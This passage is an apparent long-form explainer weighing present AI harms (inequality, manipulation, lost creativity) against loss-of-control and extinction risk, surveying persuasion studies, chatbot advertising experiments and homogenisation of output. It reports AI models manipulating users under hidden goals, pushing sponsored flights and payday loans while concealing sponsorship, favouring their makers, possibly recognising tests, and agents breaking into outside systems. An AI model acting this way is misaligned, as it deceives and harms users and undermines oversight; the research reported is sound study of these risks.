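# Manipulation, Lost Creativity and Inequality or AI Catastrophe: Which Should Policy Put First?

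## The case for putting inequality, creativity and manipulation first

Policymakers have two worries about artificial intelligence (AI). One is the damage it is doing now to wages, culture and people's ability to make up their own minds. The other is that future systems could escape human control and kill a great many people, perhaps everyone. Which worry should come first is disputed. In *The biggest risks of AI don't come from it getting smarter*, published in The Policymaker in June 2023, Jenny Gordon argued that governments should address inequality, the loss of creativity and self-interested manipulation before they worry much about human extinction. Gordon is an Australian economist who spent ten years at the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, and later served as chief economist at the foreign ministry.

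Gordon's first risk concerns who gets the good jobs. In her account, factories in the middle phase of industrialisation needed both machines and workers, unions were strong, and the middle class grew. Computers and robots then saved labour, deregulation weakened the unions, and trade with low-wage countries sharpened competition. Employers began to pay for brains more than for strength, so education became the way up. For a while, more children reached university, firms hired widely at entry level, and able people rose. But a widening income gap also sorts families into richer and poorer districts and schools, and digital technology reduces the number of entry-level openings in the skilled professions. When openings are few, people with connections take more of them. AI speeds this up because the tasks it replaces are less and less routine. Gordon's remedy is for governments to reduce wage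 inequality and improve education and job opportunities across the whole population, rather than to regulate AI.

The second risk is that knowledge becomes less original. Developers train AI on existing material, so its output leans toward what is already popular. People publish that output, developers train later models on it, and the results become more average. Gordon expects AI to speed up the production of digital content while the share that is original keeps falling. She proposes filtering training data so that it adds something new, and using AI to spot novelty and give it more weight. She also suggests internationally agreed filters for content that could magnify harm.

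Manipulation, the third risk, starts with people who want to steer others' behaviour for their own ends. They could use AI to reinforce exclusionary views or to stop people from getting redress for harm. Gordon thinks it is even more dangerous to give a system one objective and let it ignore the side effects. Her example is a firm that uses AI to guarantee delivery of its own stock, and the connected systems then block everyone else's deliveries, including those of the emergency services. She would decouple systems from one another to limit the means available to them, and would restrict which tasks people can automate in this way. She admits that this risk is "the closest to the existential risk" that technology leaders fear, but she traces the danger to a person who chose the objective and let the system pursue it by any means.

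### What Gordon was answering

Those technology leaders had spoken three weeks earlier, on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most capable systems. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories. The statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), acknowledged a broad range of urgent risks from AI and said that people find the most severe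 ones hard to raise in public.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had objected before Gordon, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the same day as the statement. They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they ought to shut down their data centres at once. Since they did not, they presumably thought the danger was some way off and depended on an unforeseeable scientific advance. In that case, the harms already under way "should be our priority". The three also argued that a "rogue human" using AI could do the feared damage much sooner than a rogue machine, and that the regulations the industry leaders were proposing would entrench their own power.

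Writers on both sides use several terms loosely. A near-term harm is damage that AI systems already in use are causing, or that people expect them to cause within a few years. A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a million deaths, 100 billion dollars or a comparable social breakdown. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed two million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one.

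Loss of control describes how harm comes about, whatever its size. It means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The International AI Safety Report 2026 discusses such scenarios, which could arise if systems learned to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the risk as hypothesised in its own account of the report, and notes that regaining control could be expensive or even impossible. Loss of control could lead to extinction, but people could also cause a catastrophe with AI that does exactly what they tell it.

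### Four premises

Written out, the case for dealing with present harms first has four premises.

1. The present harms are real and growing. AI is already widening inequality, narrowing creative variety and helping some people to manipulate others.
2. Loss of control is speculative. It depends on systems that do not exist yet, or on behaviour that nobody has shown to be beyond correction.
3. Attention is limited. Legislators' time, research money and public concern that go to catastrophe are not available for the present harms.
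4. The two problems are separate. Work on one does little to solve the other.

These premises are meant to show that policy should address the present harms first. The first two contrast the evidence for the two problems. The third is why policymakers would have to choose between them. The fourth is needed because they wouldn't have to rank the problems if a single set of measures could reduce both. Even a reader who accepts all four premises still needs a rule for weighing a likely, moderate harm against an unlikely, enormous one, and Gordon's version of the argument doesn't include one.

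Hardly anyone defends all of the premises. Gordon's third risk is hard to reconcile with the fourth premise, as she partly concedes. Lazar and colleagues weaken that premise further. They want institutions that reduce today's risks and leave society better prepared for new ones, and they ask why anyone would trust us with future dangers if we neglect the present ones. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan, one of Lazar's co-authors, returned to the second premise with Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay groups AI with electricity and the internet, which had large effects without becoming anything like a separate species.

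The third premise has the most vocal defenders. It underlies the distraction argument, the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms (whether it does is an empirical question). In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, Hanna and Bender wanted research and policy to concentrate on "not using this technology to hurt people". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, still held this view in May 2026, when she told the BBC that AI companies' warnings draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour (reproduced in the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

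### The argument returns in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing toward self-improving superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people and keeps improving itself. He wrote that the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The warning had a receptive audience because both companies had disclosed over the summer that their AI agents had broken into outside computer systems.

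Some details complicate the picture of Coxon as a whistleblower. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he left before any of his shares vested, which weakens the suspicion that he was promoting the company. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared what the race would make companies do later. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* prints Hubinger's reply, which puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet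 for aligning superintelligence.

Within a week the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were calling for a slowdown, and critics revived the objections of 2023. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, declined to guess whether the executives believed their own warnings. She objected instead to how such talk is used, as "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She also found the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines when the warnings came.

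Philip Ball argued in October, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that it is a mistake to debate the probabilities at all, because the industry has already set the terms of the debate. He complains that journalists showed remarkably little curiosity about where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed that whoever builds the technology must know best. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, is much milder. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", he told Mills (2026) in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, but he fears that this worry leaves no room for anything else. He wants policy to encourage employers to use AI to extend what workers can do instead of replacing them. He also wants attention for schools, which AI is damaging even though it might become a universal tutor.

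Mark O'Connell had interviewed believers in AI extinction for a book a decade earlier and remained unpersuaded. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic owed him several thousand dollars, his share of a 1.5 billion dollar class-action settlement with authors over their books. An article in The Nation argues that the AI to fear now is the kind that follows the orders of the people who control it. Its main example is Lavender, a tool that, by a journalist's account, the Israeli military used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. The article also grants that the researchers' fears are more than fearmongering, and it calls for governments to nationalise AI companies and set up international non-proliferation controls.

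More recently, NV's *Самый большой риск для человечества от ИИ* ("The biggest risk to humanity from AI") also raised a worry similar to Gordon's about creativity. The writer, an academic, describes using AI to do several days of a research assistant's work in under half an hour, and is troubled by the next step, when AI begins to propose the research questions too. The writer considers the displacement of human thought a greater risk than job loss, but disagrees with Gordon about inequality and thinks AI is unusually well placed to help people with less skill and education.

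### Acemoglu's economic version

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate, has developed the economic side of the case in the most detail. In *Harms of AI* (2021), he argued that the harms come from how companies and governments develop and use AI "against workers and citizens", not from the nature of the technology. He granted that there was no conclusive evidence that these harms were imminent or substantial, but thought it worth understanding them before they became hard to reverse. He also doubted that competition alone could contain them.

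In a July 2026 essay, published in Chinese by Huxiu as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), Acemoglu expects AI to be able to take over less than 5% of work completely in the next ten years, because whole jobs demand a reliability that it lacks and because organisations change slowly. He argues that hype and extreme fear both do damage by misdirecting what people build. Humans reason well from a few examples and learn from one another, whereas AI finds patterns in enormous quantities of data, so he thinks the two should complement each other. One example would be a tool that predicts where a pupil will struggle and leaves the teaching to the teacher.

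Companies build few such tools, which Acemoglu blames on the big firms' reliance on selling software and advertising, a concentrated market, and a fixation on matching or surpassing human intelligence. ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026) also describes a vicious circle in which businesses expect technology companies to offer only automation and plan accordingly, and technology companies see those plans and conclude that nobody wants anything else. Acemoglu's remedies include taxing labour and capital at the same rate, subsidising demonstration projects and taxing digital advertising. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same*, that he did not think liberal democracy could survive if half the population or more became jobless.

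His position on loss of control is less clear-cut than Gordon's. In Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, which first appeared in September 2026, he sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control. He attributes the summer's incidents to "distorted intelligence", which companies produce when they train models to score well on crude measures, and he would confine AI to narrow, well-defined tasks. Yet he calls preventing a rogue superintelligence "the more urgent challenge" and separates it from the question of whose interests AI serves. This is nearly the fourth premise, but with the opposite ranking. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, replied that AI can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that safety researchers have traditionally feared this combination.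 He also objected that confining AI to safe domains would leave experimentation to a few.

### AlgorithmWatch's middle position

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, says that it takes both short-term and long-term risks seriously and rejects only the exclusive focus on superintelligence. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp criticise longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions, on three grounds. First, its proponents treat very powerful AI as inevitable, although societies could decide whether to build it. Second, they assign probabilities to unprecedented events using personal judgement, with no observed frequencies to support them. Third, the resulting calculations look neutral but leave out rights and dignity, which do not multiply across trillions of future people.

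Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on present accountability and research on long-term safety could inform each other. They argue that a method of calculation prevents this by letting even a small chance of extinction outweigh everything else. They also describe a path to disaster that longtermists tend to neglect, in which human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to coordinate, and the world then cannot deal with existential threats of any kind. Their own programme consists of assessing AI's effects on fundamental rights, testing how chatbots handle elections, and reporting on data centres and the people who train AI.

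Kayser-Bril, a colleague at the same organisation, is harsher about motives. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he contrasts AI companies with the tobacco industry, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives talk up a future danger to make present ones look small and to seem like the only people able to manage it. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept promoting it than that they conspired.

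### Those who put catastrophe first

Coxon would put the danger first because of its size. "No other human activity poses this level of danger", he wrote. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* gives his proposals, which start with agreements on pace between American companies and extend to a temporary ban on improving what models can do. His main argument concerns competition, because he thinks a company under pressure to race has to cut corners in its oversight. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia distorsionada* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that progress should slow, but he too cited competitive pressure, which he said keeps his company from slowing down alone.

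American politicians with quite different views responded. Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator, pressed for a ban on superintelligence, the Republican Ted Cruz called AI a catastrophic risk, and the Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked for a testing regime and talks with China. They had reason to think voters were receptive. David Shor, a data scientist cited by The Nation, found that 64% of voters consider it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

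People can take extinction seriously without neglecting AI's other harms. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said when he released the 2023 statement that governments and industry were already dealing with misinformation and malicious use, and that they also needed to confront the threat to human existence. So he accepts Gordon's first premise but denies that limited attention forces a choice.

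## How AI is used to manipulate people for someone else's gain

Gordon's third risk is that someone will use AI to get what they want from other people. A company might want a sale, a campaign a vote, or a fraudster a bank transfer. Until recently, they needed people to do the talking. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can hold the same conversation with thousands of people at once, without breaks. Whether this is manipulation depends on how the conversation influences people.

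### From a hidden goal to a changed mind

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communication, honest or not. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, and so bypasses their own judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) similarly distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation avoids that scrutiny, for instance by misrepresenting the facts or playing on a known bias. The paper counts this process as a harm in itself, whatever the outcome. Someone who invents a story to frighten a man into seeing his doctor has manipulated him, even though the visit may do him good.

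A party that wants to use a model in this way starts with a goal, such as selling seats on a particular airline. The easiest way to give the model this goal is through the system prompt, a set of instructions that whoever runs the chatbot places before the conversation and that users normally don't see. It takes more work to train the model further on examples of successful persuasion, or to use a second model to pick the most persuasive reply. During the conversation, the model selects which facts to mention and how to frame them. The user then changes an opinion, signs something or pays, and may never learn that there was a goal.

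### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested the middle of this chain in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. The researchers measured the effect as the difference, in percentage points, between these participants' average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were more persuasive than a 200-word written message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

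In the study's headline results, post-training, meaning training applied after a model has learned to produce language, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting raised it by up to 27%. Both figures are relative increases. When the prompt said only to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved average agreement by 8.34 points. When it told them to concentrate on facts and evidence, they moved it by 10.60 points, which is 2.26 points or 27% more. If the control group finished at an average of 50, the basic prompt would take people to about 58 and the better one to just under 61. Similarly, the 51% refers to Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, which went from about 6 points to about 9 with post-training. These averages don't show how many people changed sides, since a ten-point shift could mean that everyone moved a little or that a minority moved a lot.

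Reward modelling was the post-training method that worked. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points for the open models and about 0.6 for the commercial ones. Training the models to imitate the most persuasive earlier dialogues produced no reliable gain.

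Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. So a campaign doesn't need the largest model or a file on every voter. The small Llama model, once tuned, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and anyone can run a model of that size without a company's safeguards.

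Persuasion depended mostly on how much information the models gave. Conversations with more checkable claims moved people further, by about 0.3 points per claim, and prompts based on psychological techniques such as moral reframing did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. The additional claims were less reliable, though. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, according to an automated check whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the prompt to use facts cut the accurate share from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one experiment. Reward modelling lowered the open models' accuracy by about two points. Combining the most persuasive settings had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had started out opposed, and almost 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

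The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it said more that was untrue but didn't convince more people. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. This puts the technique somewhere between persuasion and manipulation. It appeals to evidence, as rational persuasion should, but some of the evidence is false, and nobody can check 22 claims (the average under the most persuasive settings) during a short chat. A party that tunes a model to persuade is likely to get a less truthful one, even if it didn't intend to.

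### Better than professionals, and not only at changing opinions

The same research group later tested AI against people who argue professionally or competitively. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Many returned for a second round after studying the AI that had beaten them, and narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words almost instantly, while a debater's average reply was 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

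In another part of the study, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real money for Save the Children. Both communicated by text, which presumably suits a language model better than it suits canvassers used to talking to donors.

Changes in opinion also don't reliably predict what people will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, using their own names and email addresses, after chatting with an AI for about seven minutes. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat about something neutral. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures.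 The fact-heavy approach, among the best at changing minds, came last of eight strategies for getting people to sign, although even it added 16 points. The changes of opinion came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign could therefore gain a good deal from AI by getting its existing supporters to act, even if it converted nobody.

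### Whether manipulative tactics work better

Unlike these experiments, the Google DeepMind study isolates manipulation in the narrow sense by counting how often a model tries to manipulate people and separately measuring how much they change. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on the company's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The conversations were about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was explicitly told to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had the hidden goal but was told not to deceive or invent things. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

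For the policy conversations only, the researchers used an AI judge to look for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and maligning other people. The cues appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal, so the goal alone was enough to produce some manipulation.

The number of cues the model used was not reliably related to how much it influenced people. On public policy, both versions of the model had more influence than the cards, but the version that used over three times as many cues did not change people's beliefs or actions significantly more than the other. In the investment task, instructions to manipulate helped the model strengthen views people already leaned towards, but not reverse those views or get people to stake money on them. With the supplements,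 only the version given openly manipulative instructions reversed more preferences than the cards did, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from a test on Americans may not apply to Indians.

Maligning others and making listeners doubt their surroundings were associated with more change, while appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less. This doesn't show that guilt backfires, because the model may have used guilt when a listener was already resisting, and the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

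In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 people saw pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in eleven scenarios. They readily spotted commercial agendas, intrusions on privacy and false claims to authority. They often failed to notice manipulation through flattery, politeness or long replies, which looked like normal chatbot behavior. Some who noticed a tactic preferred it anyway because they found it comforting or convenient. The study is small, but it suggests that safety tests focused on obvious cues, such as threats and false deadlines, could miss the same tactics that users miss.

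### Advertising in chatbots

Unlike a campaign, which has to find its listeners, a chatbot company already has an audience. In early 2026 OpenAI began selling advertising space in ChatGPT. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), OpenAI reported on 31 August that this business had reached an annualised run rate of 1 billion dollars, a figure that projects recent income over a full year. OpenAI says that the advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. The experiments below test what models do when an operator wants their answers to favour a sponsor, so they aren't evidence that ChatGPT's answers do.

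*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as travel assistants. The system prompt encouraged each model to favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission, but left the decision to the model. When a simulated customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

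Customers who sounded well off got the sponsored flight more often, 64% of the time against 49% for those who sounded poor. To see what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues described the choice with a formula:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁)

Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the cheaper one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The term α is the model's baseline preference for the sponsored flight, β the weight it gives to the customer's loss and γ the weight it gives to the company's gain. Because the sponsored flight costs more, the middle term is negative when β is positive, and it moves closer to zero as the customer gets richer. Most models favoured the sponsor by default but did so less when the customer would lose more. The size of the commission had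 a less consistent effect, so the models seem to have been following a suggestion more than calculating a profit.

In a second experiment, the models behaved in subtler ways that are closer to manipulation. The customer asked to book a particular flight, and every model sometimes interrupted with a sponsored alternative, GPT-5.1 in 88% of trials. On average, the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the cases where they brought up the alternative. Claude 4.5 Opus, which was among the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight, concealed the sponsorship in 98%. Grok 4.1 Fast nearly always described the sponsored flight more flatteringly, although the researchers had assigned the sponsors at random. The models did not lie about prices, durations or stopovers, so a test that looked only for false statements would have missed this behavior.

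Customers can sharply reduce sponsored recommendations by adding a short request to their message. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on ten open models and two from OpenAI, then tested a request that the assistant set out every flight in a neutral comparison table and pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open models and from 53.0% to zero on OpenAI's. The starting figures are uncertain, since a different AI judge put the open models' rate at 71% on the same replies, but the fall was large with either judge.

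The table probably matters less than the title suggests. The request also tells the model how to choose, and telling it to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, with no table, reduced the rate for the open models to 2.4%. Asking the assistant to act as an independent adviser was much less effective, leaving the rate at 20%. So the remedy works for customers who know what they want and suspect they may not be getting it, but customers who haven't been told about the sponsorship have less reason to be suspicious.

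The replication left one case open, in which the researchers had a user describe money troubles to an assistant instructed to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans. The two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted promotions by searching for lenders' names and similar phrases, and a manual check suggested that this was rarely wrong. These models are older or smaller, but the newer GPT-5.1 also recommended predatory loans in 71% of trials in the original study. Maier and colleagues argue that neither a clever prompt nor a price-comparison site helps someone in distress who isn't shopping around, which leaves it to developers to train their models to refuse.

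Ji and colleagues built an economic model of a chatbot company with no competitors and found that advertising income can pay for useful service to people who would otherwise get none. Other users lose out, because the company makes its middle-priced plans worse so that it can charge more for the plan without advertisements. In some versions of the model, consumers do better under a moderate cap on advertising than under a ban or no limit. These results are theoretical, and the model treats interference with the advice users receive as a loss of quality, which might understate the harm to someone who took out a ruinous loan on that advice.

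### Models on their makers' scandals

A company could also have its model favour the company. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, collected 206 unfavourable news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss them, using 25 question templates. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was. The researchers then checked whether models were especially favourable towards their own maker, after adjusting for how favourable each model was in general and how easy each scandal was to excuse.

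Models from four companies showed favouritism. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (total), xAI's scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no sign of it. A model scoring near 1 would be so absurdly biased that nobody would trust it, but biases as small as these are harder to detect. Finding them took thousands of answers, and a user reading just one would have no way to see them.

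The cause is unknown. A company may have trained its models to protect its reputation, or the habit may have come from something innocent, such as training text written by employees. Finke and Casper also consider the possibility that a model developed the aim by itself. Only the first would be manipulation for someone else's gain, but a company's instructions have interfered with what its model tells people before. xAI's head of engineering has acknowledged a change to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, that made it reject sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. At all four companies, the newest model was the least partial, which may be progress or may mean that newer models are better at recognising a test.

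### Outside the laboratory

An obvious objection to the persuasion experiments is that they paid people for their attention, whereas in real life a voter can close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues raised this in 2025 and suggested that people might be least willing to sit through the long, dense conversations that work best. The petition study similarly concluded that the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage at all. The effects also fade. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift, so a ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four.

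This objection applies strongly to a campaign that sends messages to strangers, but much less to the owner of a chatbot that people already consult. Hundreds of millions of people talk to such systems every week without being paid to, sometimes about politics. An advertiser also has little reason to care if the influence fades, because it only has to last until the customer clicks.

The same methods can also do good. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with AI led people to give up conspiracy beliefs, and others in which they led people to adopt them. Their own AI raised money for children. These results are a good reason not to treat persuasive AI as harmful in itself, but they don't show that the good and bad uses will balance. The model instructed to fabricate was about as convincing as the one that used only ordinary argument, so truth had no clear advantage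 in those conversations. If rival campaigns used equally good models, some of their efforts would presumably cancel out, but a user who asks a travel assistant for a flight hears from only one side.

There is much less evidence from actual elections than from experiments. In their study of debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigners and people running covert influence operations have begun using AI to exchange text messages with voters. These reports show that AI is being used this way, but not whether it changes votes. To find out, researchers would need to compare voters contacted by a campaign's AI with similar voters who were not, including everyone who ignored the message. A ten-point shift among the few who stay in the conversation for nine minutes could be a very small shift across the electorate, though a small shift may decide a close election.

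Fraud works differently, because a fraudster doesn't need to persuade the average target. A scheme can be profitable if one target in a thousand sends money, provided that the other 999 conversations cost almost nothing, and with AI a gang's staff no longer limits how many conversations it can hold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe the use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but add that systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited. The documented cases show that the harm is already happening, but supporting the claim in Gordon's argument that it is growing would require data from one year to the next.

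## How AI makes ideas and creative works more alike

Unlike manipulation, the loss of creativity that Gordon fears can happen without anyone intending it. In The Policymaker she described a reversion to the mean, "where the mean is dictated by training data". Researchers call this homogenisation, meaning that many people's ideas or works become less varied, even where each one is good. Gordon predicts that what people make with AI will grow more alike, and there is fairly good evidence for this. She also predicts that AI will add little that is really new, which has looked wrong since the summer of 2026, at least in mathematics.

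### Why the output converges

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and picking one. If people asked for a metaphor about time choose a river 60% of the time, a thief 30% and something rarer 10%, a model that had learned these proportions exactly and picked according to them would reproduce them. But developers usually restrict the choice, because very unlikely words are often nonsense. One common setting keeps only the most likely options that together make up 90% of the probability. If this setting applied to whole metaphors, it would remove the rare ones, and the model would choose a river about 67% of the time and a thief about 33%.

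Preference training narrows the choice further. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model (a reward model) to predict those preferences, and adjust the first model to score well. In the standard version, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the predicted score and β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. If the river scores 1, everything else scores 0.5 and β is 0.25, the river's share rises from 60% to about 92%. A mild preference has become a near-monopoly. The scores themselves can also hide disagreement. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 people judge each of a large set of answers, and found that reward models matched human ratings less well where people's tastes differed. Developers who train on such scores are assuming a single standard of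 quality where people have several.

Works can also become more alike because many people consult the same few models. Writers who would otherwise draw on different books and experiences get suggestions from the same set of probabilities when they ask the same chatbot. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, a 2026 paper on writing and problem solving, raises the possibility that several assistants with different roles would expose writers to a wider range of ideas, though they might also be distracting. Using several assistants could widen that range only if they really differed from one another.

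Model collapse, the loss of rare content when developers train models on other models' output, is slower. Suppose that one in every thousand texts a model writes contains some unusual idea, and that a developer trains a new model on 1,000 of the old model's texts. The chance that none of them contains the idea is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If none does, the new model can't learn the idea or pass it on. After five generations, each trained only on the output of the last, the chance that the idea has gone is about 73%. This can happen even if no model favours popular ideas, because rare ideas are more likely to be left out of a sample by chance.

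Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this collapse in *Nature* in 2024 by training successive versions of a small language model, each on text from the one before. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that the collapse depends on discarding the old data. It did not occur when they kept the human text and added the models' output to it. So this part of Gordon's prediction depends on what developers do. They can preserve older human writing, but an idea first published this year has to compete with a great deal of machine-written text.

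### Measuring variety

To compare sets of texts, researchers turn each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is their similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The variety of n works is then the average distance over all pairs:

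D = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two works in a pair and the sum counts each pair once.

In a hypothetical example, three people each write a story about the sea. An AI suggests a treasure map to all of them, and they rewrite their stories to include it. Readers rate each version out of ten. Two-dimensional embeddings are enough for this example, though real ones have hundreds of dimensions or more.

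| Story | Rating alone | Rating with AI | Direction alone | Direction with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutiny | 5 | 6 | 0° | 30° |
| Treasure map | 6 | 7 | 60° | 60° |
| Talking whale | 7 | 8 | 120° | 90° |

Every story has improved by a point, but the average distance between them has fallen from 0.83 to 0.26 because the mutiny and whale stories have both become more like the treasure map story. The AI versions are better for someone who reads only one story, but reading all three offers less variety because each now has a map in it.

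The average similarity between works is a poor guide to the best work in a set. A hundred stories form 4,950 pairs, and any one story belongs to only 99 of them, or 2%. Adding or removing a masterpiece unlike anything before it would therefore hardly change the average.

### Better stories, less variety

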